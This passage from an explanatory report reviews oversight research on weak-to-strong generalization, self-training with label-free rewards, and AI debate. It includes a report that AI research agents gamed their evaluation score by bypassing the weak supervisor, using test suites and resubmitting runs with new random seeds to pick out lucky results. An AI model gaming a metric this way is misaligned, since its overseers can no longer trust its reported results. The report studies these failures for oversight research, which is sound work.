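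The idea goes back to a 2023 experiment in which Burns and colleagues had small models label training data for larger ones, the students. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The researchers tried three kinds of task: 22 datasets of two-choice language questions, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment; chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best first move; and OpenAI's own preference data for ChatGPT, where the student acted as a reward model and predicted which answer people preferred.

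Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the gap is small | PGR falls |
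| ChatGPT preferences | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

The worst result came from reward modeling, the task closest to real oversight, because RLHF trains models against a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Their most successful improvement, the auxiliary confidence loss, lets the student partly trust itself. Instead of the weak label alone, the student trains towards

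target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

where α is usually 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives a 20% chance that an answer is correct and the student gives 90%. The student's 90% rounds to 1, so the target is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 20% and make it change its mind, while the mixed target leaves it on its own side. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

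The same formula also reinforces the student's own mistakes, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the weak labels. With smaller students, the formula did slightly worse than ordinary training, and on some datasets it didn't help.

In chess, the researchers bridged a large gap between supervisor and student in several steps. The supervisor trained a somewhat larger model, which labelled data for the next one, and so on. This improved the largest students most, but helped little on language questions and not at all on preference data. For preferences, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred, raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

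### Why the student doesn't copy every mistake

It isn't obvious why a student can outperform its weak supervisor, because training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student that fitted those labels perfectly would only match the supervisor, which is a PGR of 0.

A strong student can outperform its weak labels partly because it already represents the task. On many of the language tasks, giving the largest models five solved examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them further. Burns and colleagues also tested the student with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. A probe trained on correct answers averaged 72% on the original model's activations and 78% on those of a model first trained on weak labels. Fully training the model on correct answers gave 82%. Training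 on weak labels had apparently made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's activations.

Scattered mistakes are also harder to learn than the true pattern. Suppose a supervisor sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 20% of them wrong. If the mistakes fall at random, about 80% of the labels are right in any group of similar reviews, so the student learns the right answer for the group. It could end up classifying nearly every review correctly, for a PGR close to 1. But if the 20% are exactly the sarcastic reviews, a student that can recognise sarcasm can learn to give the wrong answer whenever it finds some. It would then match the labels perfectly and score 80%, like its supervisor, for a PGR of 0.

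Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though larger networks can memorise more. In early experiments with artificial supervisors, students also improved more when the mistakes were harder to imitate.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this intuition into a theorem:

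student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

All three quantities are average squared distances. The two errors measure distance from the truth, and the misfit measures how far the trained student's answers are from the weak labels. The student's error is therefore lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit.

The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth, and that the functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also learnable. In the simplest case, these functions form a flat space, like a plane in a room, and the weak labels lie off the plane. Training finds the point on the plane nearest to the labels. The truth, the labels and this point form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the gain exactly equals the misfit. If the supervisor's squared error is 25, and 16 of it lies in directions the student can't represent,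 training removes the 16 and leaves the student with a squared error of 9.

Developers can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers, but they can treat it as a gain only if the assumptions hold. A student that can't represent the truth may differ from the weak labels because it gets some correctly labeled examples wrong. Charikar and colleagues therefore add error terms for students that only approximate the truth and for limited data.

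Real neural networks usually don't satisfy the convexity assumption either. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) avoids the assumption by using mixtures of several strong models. This adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. The paper also extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If a network is large enough and trains for long enough to fit the supervisor's mistakes, its misfit is zero, so neither version guarantees any gain.

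### When the student learns the mistakes too

Students in the 2023 experiment copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, a perfect student would agree with it on only those 60% of questions. A student that agrees with it on 75% must share its mistakes on at least 15% of all questions. Burns and colleagues found that, on every kind of task, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes.

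Students also got worse if they trained for too long. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, accuracy on the preference data often rose at first, then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on preferences and 0.15 on language questions. But finding that moment required correct answers, so the researchers don't count this as a usable method.

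Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, worked out how a strong model can learn something its weak teacher cannot in a small artificial problem. They illustrate this with pictures of dogs, which a network can recognise by the face, which is easy, or by the tail, which is harder. The weak model can use only faces, so it guesses when a picture shows just a tail. When a picture shows both, the weak model labels it correctly because of the face, and the strong model can learn from that label what the tail means. The strong model can then recognise pictures with only a tail, even though the weak labels for those pictures are no better than chance.

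With plenty of data, the strong model reaches almost perfect accuracy while still disagreeing with many of the weak labels. In the researchers' experiments, training it further until it fitted every label brought its error back up to about the weak model's level. With little data, the strong model memorises irrelevant detail, and whether it still learns the hard sign depends on the amount of data. Both results require enough examples that show the easy and hard signs together. If the cases a supervisor can judge have nothing in common with the cases it can't, the strong model has no such examples from which to learn the hard sign.

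### Choosing which labels and supervisors to trust

Later methods are designed to leave out the harmful labels. Lang and colleagues train the student to estimate the probability that it can already answer a question correctly. If this probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows the PGR for a 14-billion-parameter student under each of two supervisors.

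| Supervisor | Questions | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Science | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | Yes-or-no reading | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | Everyday reasoning | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Science | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Yes-or-no reading | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Everyday reasoning | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

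Selective training did best in all six cases, though it once beat another recent method by only 0.06 points of accuracy. It also needs some correct answers so that the student can learn to estimate when it is right. Lang and colleagues trained this skill on a separate set of science questions, and it carried over unevenly. Given one question the student could answer and one it couldn't, its estimate ranked the answerable one higher 89% of the time on other science questions but only 48% of the time on school mathematics, where guessing would give 50%. The method is therefore least reliable on new and harder kinds of problems, where a developer would most want to use it.

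*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) examines the supervisor instead. The researchers use questions with known answers to train a small network to estimate whether the supervisor's answer is correct, based on the supervisor's internal state as it finishes the answer. They then apply the network to other datasets of the same type. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates.

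On multiple-choice questions, training on trusted labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. With a supervisor that scored 52.6%, the largest student scored 87.1% with trusted labels and 87.0% with correct labels. But it scored 79.4% before any training and 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels. The untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.78, and the student trained on randomly chosen labels would have 0.97. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only improvement over the untrained student. By that measure, randomly chosen labels produced 87% of the improvement that correct labels did, and trusted labels produced 101%.

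In chess, the largest Qwen student solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on trusted labels from a supervisor that solved only 6.9%, while a student given the same number of correct solutions solved 39.9%. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles rather than the labels, since training on the same trusted puzzles with correct moves gave a score of 43.6%. Using each student as the next one's supervisor raised the final score to 48.2%. The result reversed with OLMo2, another family of models, where the largest student solved 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with correct ones. The trust estimates also became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

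Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that choosing the most accurate supervisor can be a mistake. The simple linear students they study inherit only the part of a supervisor's error that they can represent. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

A developer can't tell from the labels alone which case applies. In another example, the same supervisor gives the same labels under two possible truths. Training on the labels reduces the squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 under one, but increases it from 3.25 to 4.25 under the other. The developer needs some correct answers to tell the two apart, though perhaps not many. To weight five supervisors, a developer has to estimate at most four unknown quantities, however large the student is.

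Li and Cai tested this only on synthetic data. Their proofs cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which isn't the case in ordinary language model training. They don't establish how often accurate supervisors are poor teachers in practice.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had used AI agents to search for better weak-to-strong training methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the study, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own workspace, and shared findings through a forum and a code store. They had to train a strong model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to predict which of two chat answers was better, using labels from the weaker Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The agents had no access to the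 correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR.

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

These figures don't show that the agents were four times as good at research. The two people spent about 110 hours tuning existing methods, assuming they worked eight hours a day. The agents started with the researchers' code for those methods and could also invent new ones. Correct answers, which a supervisor of a superhuman model would lack, also guided the agents' search. The student never trained on these answers, but the server had to compare the agents' predictions with them to calculate each PGR.

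Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code. The researchers allowed changes to the methods' settings for the new tasks, but not to the methods themselves.

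Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, not the one that reached 0.97. The method treats the supervisor as a noisy source and uses Bayes' rule to combine each weak label with the strong model's own prediction. On the production data, those predictions were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited them poorly, since they asked only for a one-word choice between two answers and didn't let the model reason first.

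Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relied even more on the strong model. Without using any labels, it looked for a direction in the model's internal states that separated better answers from worse ones. It then used the weak labels to determine which end of this direction meant "better" and to run a first round of training. After that, it adjusted the model to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two options were swapped. Such methods can work well when the strong model already clearly favors one answer, but the trial with Sonnet 4 suggests that they help much less when it doesn't.

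The agents also looked for ways around the task. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. In coding, one ran the programs against tests to find out which were correct. Agents also grouped programs by the model that had written them, since some models were right more often than others. They resubmitted work with different random seeds to pick out lucky results. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions stopped the behaviour only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

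The agents did best when each started from a different suggestion, even a vague one. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. A fixed workflow made them do worse. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. That seems right for problems with a reliable score, but the agents' shortcuts show how hard it is to make one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later gave similar agents problems that public benchmarks already measure.

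### How well a small model stands in for a person

All these experiments use a small model in place of a human supervisor, and language models may copy human mistakes more easily than they copy a small model's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of a small model's mistakes, but this trend could reverse with human labels, because larger models are also better at predicting people. Different people judging computer programs made many of the same mistakes, which a student can learn as a pattern.

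Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy directly by having third graders supervise today's strongest models. A simpler version would use adults without specialist knowledge. The adults could label questions with known answers, and researchers could pick a small model that makes as many mistakes on the same questions. If student models copied the adults' mistakes more often than the small model's, and larger student models did so most, the published PGRs would be too optimistic about human supervision.

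Burns and colleagues also used images to test whether students do well only because their training text already contained human-level answers. They had AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervise models built on DINO, which had learned from pictures without labels. The student did much better than AlexNet, so it didn't need to have seen the answers beforehand. But it only had to recognise things that people can recognise. If no person had the ability being tested, nobody could supply the correct answers needed to measure how much of it the student lacked.

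These experiments also measure how accurately a student judges a fixed set of examples. Burns and colleagues didn't train another model to maximise a student's scores, as RLHF would, but they list this as future work. Even a student with a PGR of 0.97 makes some mistakes, and reinforcement learning would push the new model towards answers that exploit them.

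## Can a model train itself on its own judgments?

Weak labels are often enough because the strong model can already do the task. A developer might therefore drop the labels and use self-training, which trains a model on labels or rewards derived from its own outputs. Self-training is attractive where no person can supply correct labels, but it can replace supervision only if it works without an outside check on the model's answers.

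### An outside check is still supervision

In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on questions whose answers the developer knows. The developer keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer, trains the model on it, and repeats the process, so nobody has to write the reasoning by hand. *Quiet-STaR* (2024), a follow-up, says that human-written reasoning is expensive and that it offers no clear path to solving problems too hard for the people writing it.

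RLVR also trains a model on its own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go purely by playing against itself. In each case, the standard for a good attempt comes from outside the model, from an answer key, a test suite or the rules of Go. AlphaGo Zero could become far stronger than human players because the rules determine who won, however strong the players are. An answer key is more limited, since someone has to find the answers first.

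*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, sorts training methods into five levels according to which parts of the process people still control. It considers the sources of rewards and tasks separately. At the far end of the scale, the rewards need no human feedback and the models generate their own tasks.

### Votes, confidence and self-grading

The simplest label-free reward is a majority vote. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model writes many responses to a question, and a program finds the most common final answer. Each response with this answer gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

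Adding votes shows more reliably which answer a model leans towards, so it helps only if the model already leans towards the right one. On a question with two possible answers, the majority of five independent votes is right 68% of the time if each vote is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. With 31 votes, the figures are 87% and 13%.

Training then strengthens the model's leaning toward its majority answer. Suppose each round doubles the odds of that answer. An answer that starts at 60% rises to 75%, 86% and 92% over three rounds, whether or not it is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains a larger share of the vote.

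When many answers are possible, the right one can win with 30% of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered, but it loses if 35% go to the same wrong answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this is a particular risk on complex reasoning tasks, where the majority may share a systematic error.

A confidence reward doesn't compare answers at all. One common version rewards low entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities. Before writing each token, the model gives every possible token a probability p, and the entropy of that choice is

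H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H of the model's next-token distribution is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and 0.33 if the split is 90 to 10. The reward is −H averaged over the whole response, so training favours responses in which the model was nearly certain of every token. This works even for text with no final answer to count, but the model gets the same reward for being certain of something false.

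*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several variants. One rewards the probability of the entire response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token response has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token response has a probability of 0.003%, so this reward also favours short responses.

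A self-rewarding model writes several responses, scores each one, and trains on those scores. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, use a related reward: the probability that an evaluator model answers yes to a question such as "Is the answer correct?". They report accuracy comparable to training with labels. Self-grading can work where checking is easier than producing, because a model may notice an error on rereading that it missed while writing. If it misses the error again, it scores the response as if it were correct. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) describes training signals that come only from the model itself as often unstable and prone to drift.

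Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward a model for responses to which a second model assigns high probability. As they argue, a model can't game this reward by agreeing with itself, but different models often make the same mistakes, and the second model also assigns high probability to clichés.

### Searching for labels that fit together

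Votes and confidence scores judge each question separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look instead for a set of labels that makes sense across a whole dataset. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives each set of true-or-false labels a score:

score = α × Σ log P(label | its example, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

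The sum is high when the pretrained model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea. The weight α usually starts at 50. Simple rules determine what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right.

The paper illustrates the score with two pairs of opposite claims. In the first pair, one claim says that lying is more harmless than honesty and the other says the reverse. The second pair does the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The rules allow one true claim in each pair. Labels that favour honesty and correct code score well because they fit what the model has learned about harmlessness. Labels that favour honesty but also cheating follow no obvious idea, so they predict one another badly. Without the rules, the search could get a high score by labelling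 everything true, and on one of the datasets it almost always did.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds the labelled set step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. Then it picks an example, gives it the label the model considers most likely in light of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the label if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the label with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and slowly shrinks. This lets the search explore early on, when it would accept a fall of 5 points 61% of the time. After a thousand steps, it would accept the same fall only 2% of the time. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced.

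The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after training or prompting with labels from different sources.

| Task | ICM labels | Ground truth | Crowd labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| Is this answer to a question about common misconceptions true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |
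| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% |

For the comparison of replies, the "correct" choice was the majority verdict of four people, while each crowd label came from one person. The result therefore shows that the model's own labels were better for predicting a group's opinion than labels from individuals. On the blog task, five human annotators chose the right post only about 60% of the time, so their labels would have been a poor guide to an ability the model already had.

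Wen and colleagues tested whether these tasks are so easy that any mostly correct labels would do. They made sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had errors placed at random, and these worked substantially worse. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better, even where they are wrong.

The researchers also trained two chat assistants from the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4. For the first, a variant of ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels and used it for reinforcement learning. They trained the second the same way, but with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse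 on mathematics and code. Another reward model, based on Claude Opus 4, did the scoring, so people might have ranked the assistants differently.

ICM fails when nothing leads the model to the concept the developer wants. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than guessing. Anthropic lists long inputs as a second limitation, because the original method has to fit many labelled examples into one prompt. The variant used for the assistant avoids this by training the model on the examples instead.

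### How much of the result holds up

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, early 2026) tested which parts of ICM matter. The team included Fabien Roger, who had worked on the original ICM paper. Giving the model just a couple of examples with random labels achieved a PGR of 0.53 to 0.93, where 0 is the model's performance without examples and 1 is its performance with many correctly labelled ones. Even random labels show the model what kind of task it faces and what form its answer should take.

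A simple combination did better still, raising the PGR to between 0.83 and 1.00 without ICM's compute-intensive search. The model labelled some examples, the researchers removed contradictions, and the model used the results as examples for the next round. It therefore seems possible to draw out what a model knows without labels, but these benchmarks are too easy to show that ICM is a particularly good way to do it.

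The team couldn't reproduce the original results with the official code, even though the original researchers confirmed the settings. On the comparisons of replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without correct answers to check against wouldn't have known when to stop. Other researchers told the team they had run into similar problems.

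Shrivastava and colleagues also found that some ground truth had leaked into the test on common misconceptions. In that test, the rule against contradictions required two answers to have the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The model has to label these all true or all false, so if it labels one correctly, it gets the others right too. The 90.9% in the table is therefore probably too high.

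These methods face a harder test when something else in the data is more noticeable than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, added a character who agreed at random with one of two solutions to a maths problem. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. It fell less with extra punctuation or a change of tense. When the methods judged whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct, almost every method's labels matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy.

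Canavan and colleagues also tested whether methods could learn to recognise malicious computer commands from data that was almost entirely safe, as real monitoring data usually is. With at most 1% malicious examples, no unsupervised method had more than a 75% chance of ranking a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained with correct labels on a much easier task, comparing numbers, reached 87% with the larger of two Llama models. They tested repeated labelling instead of ICM and didn't train any models on the labels, so ICM might do better or worse.

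These failures are hard to avoid because several sets of labels can be coherent at once. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that coherence is the best available guide when a model has to learn mostly from unlabelled data. But people's beliefs about a subject may be as coherent as the truth, and text written by people may make those beliefs easier to predict. In the vault example, labelling every video with what a person would conclude from it produces a perfectly consistent set, so a model trained without human labels can still become a human simulator.

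### Agreement on the wrong answer

Majority-vote training can go wrong even if the votes start out reliable. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with 32 votes per problem and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. On two of three training sets, voting at its peak did about as well as training on correct answers and roughly doubled the model's original score on competition problems.

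On the third set, about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about three quarters of what training on correct answers eventually achieved. Accuracy then collapsed as the model began writing strings of nearly random tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Repeating one answer is the best strategy for earning the reward, since 32 identical answers always agree. A similar collapse occurred on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the data.

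The reward jumped and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply just as accuracy fell. A developer can measure reward and KL divergence without any correct answers, so they could be used to detect a collapse this sudden. They might not reveal a gradual drift towards popular mistakes.

Several changes helped. When the researchers took labels from a single round of voting by the starting model and kept them throughout, training was stable and did about as well as with repeated voting. Training only on the one-third of problems with the clearest majorities delayed the collapse and reached accuracy comparable to training on the full set with correct answers. Checking accuracy on about 170 problems with known answers (1% of the data) also showed when to stop training.

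He and colleagues, some of whom had developed TTRL, found the same rise and fall with every vote-based or confidence-based reward they tested. The timing of the collapse depended on the starting model rather than on engineering choices. They avoided collapse by training on small datasets, even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when training on 30 problems. They suspect that the model soon settles on an answer to each problem and then has nothing left to learn, while a steady supply of new problems makes giving the same answer to every problem more rewarding.

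Other recent methods look for unreliable votes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer to each problem is and how often the leading answer changes during training. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) filters out questions on which the two most common answers have too similar a number of votes. This filtering is especially useful when a model writes its own practice questions. R-Zero, for example, favours questions on which the model is about 50% confident, which keeps the practice challenging but also makes the votes unreliable.

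Neither check catches a mistake the model makes consistently. If 28 of 32 responses share the same wrong answer, the vote makes that answer look reliable. To correct it, the developer needs information from another source. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses tools to check responses, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proposes a way to choose a limited number of problems for people to label, while the model labels the rest. In early results from He and colleagues, a model improved steadily without collapsing when its reward came from checks that are easier than solving the problem. These methods all need much less labelling than ordinary RLVR, but they bring back some form of outside check.

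### Improvement from random rewards

Some of the reported gains may have little to do with the reward. Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math could improve substantially with random or incorrect rewards, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards: a coin toss that ignores the response, a reward only for wrong answers, and a reward for matching the model's majority answer when that answer is wrong.

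A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from the model or the training procedure. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes it to contamination: benchmark problems were already in the model's training text. Further training might then only help the model recall the answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation. Standard training algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of a response, and with random rewards this limit mainly changes the model's entropy. The paper reports that its training problems don't appear in the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data.

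Under either explanation, a higher score for Qwen doesn't show that the model's votes contained useful information unless a random reward does worse. Shafayat and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B in all their experiments, and only one of their three test sets, the 2025 AIME competition, is newer than the model. Their early gains therefore need more confirmation than the collapse does. This objection applies less to Wen and colleagues, who used Llama and Claude and cite evidence that random rewards don't improve Llama in the same way. A convincing study would include several model families, problems written after the models' release, and a random reward for comparison.

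### Drawing out knowledge or adding it

He et al. conclude that rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence amplify its existing preferences and don't give it new knowledge. In their theory, this is sharpening, where the model concentrates its probability on answers it already favoured. Sharpening works if the answers the model is confident in tend to be correct, and fails badly if they don't.

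Comparisons with larger sets of correct labels support this. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to up to 30,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points. Most of the label-free methods didn't improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. The team thinks this is because longer training on correct labels teaches the model something new, which its own labels cannot do.

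Wen and colleagues found a similar limit in their reward models. With Claude Sonnet 4 and 5,000 training examples, human labels gave better results on average than ICM. On two difficult test sets, the reward model trained on human labels reached 66%, while most of the others were near chance. However, ICM with 5,000 unlabelled examples did better than training on 512 human labels. If a developer can afford only a few hundred labels, drawing out what the model knows may work better than training on those labels.

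Sharpening can still let a model do things it could hardly do before. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A model that becomes this reliable can solve longer problems without having learned any new facts, but it can't use voting to find out the result of an experiment nobody has run.

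### Whose values the model draws out

Values might suit self-training, because a language model has read a great deal about what people approve of. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgments with four open models. The labels matched at least 81% of the human judgments in a sample from one large collection. In another collection, ETHICS, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on everyday moral questions, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant.

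These figures measure agreement with particular people. The ETHICS scenarios came largely from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes ambiguous cases. The experiment therefore shows that a model can predict widely shared judgments without labels, but it provides little evidence about questions on which people disagree after careful thought.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested claims about human rights, such as that women "have the right to equal pay". ICM mislabeled 4% of the claims, while the pretrained models mislabeled 12%. All methods made fewer errors when the claims said "should have" instead of "have", possibly because "have" can describe either an ideal or current law, and labels based on either reading can be coherent.

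A developer would want a model to recognise that contested questions have no single correct label. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with liberal and conservative opinions and checked whether each method was less certain about the opinions. All the label-free methods were roughly as certain about the opinions as about the maths solutions. A developer who trained a model on the labels these methods produced could teach it to treat one side's opinion as fact.

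The poems about the sun are a simpler example of the same problem. The model may be able to identify which poem mentions the sun, but it has no way to determine that this is what the reader likes. One sentence from the reader would probably be enough, but that would be human supervision. The online announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* acknowledges that people still have to supply a task description or a constitution. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to label which responses follow such a constitution, while people check that the model interprets it as they intended. Self-training could then replace thousands of individual labels, but people would still have to choose the principles and recognise when the model had misinterpreted them.

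## Why debate might let a weak judge supervise strong models

A model that trains on its own judgments isn't rewarded for finding the mistakes it makes consistently. In debate, a second model is rewarded for finding them, and a judge who may be weaker than both models decides who wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game for training models on questions that people can't judge directly.

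Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains only what the other loses. Both debaters can be copies of the same network, which keeps them equally strong. After training, a user can use the opening answer without running the debate.

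In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover the weather, the beaches and every other destination, but the debate follows a single line of objections until neither side can change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice can't tell which opening move is best but can count the score after two strong players finish a game.

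The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent can point to, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim holds, honesty is the best way to win, and training will reward it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. In their small test with images of handwritten digits, the honest side won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and 74.4% when the liar could change its story.

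### What a debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues estimate how far debate could extend a judge's abilities by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which yes-or-no questions the program can settle with different amounts of help.

| What the program receives | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
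|---|---|---|
| The question alone | The program accepts it | P |
| One argument | Some argument makes the program accept | NP |
| An argument and a reply | Some argument makes the program accept whatever the reply | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length can grow polynomially with the question | The "yes" side can win however the other side plays | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. A single written argument would have to cover every possible reply, and there are far too many. In a debate, the opponent chooses one reply at each turn, and the judge only has to check that the moves follow the rules and count the final score. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though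 nobody has proved it.

The result assumes optimal play, in which each debater always finds the best available move. In general, this would take unlimited computing power. The result also assumes that the judge never misapplies the rules. Real debaters might both overlook the same flaw, especially if they are copies of one network, and then nobody would point it out.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find optimal play, or that debaters who play almost optimally will be nearly honest. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer practice it, and then lose to a model that starts lying again.

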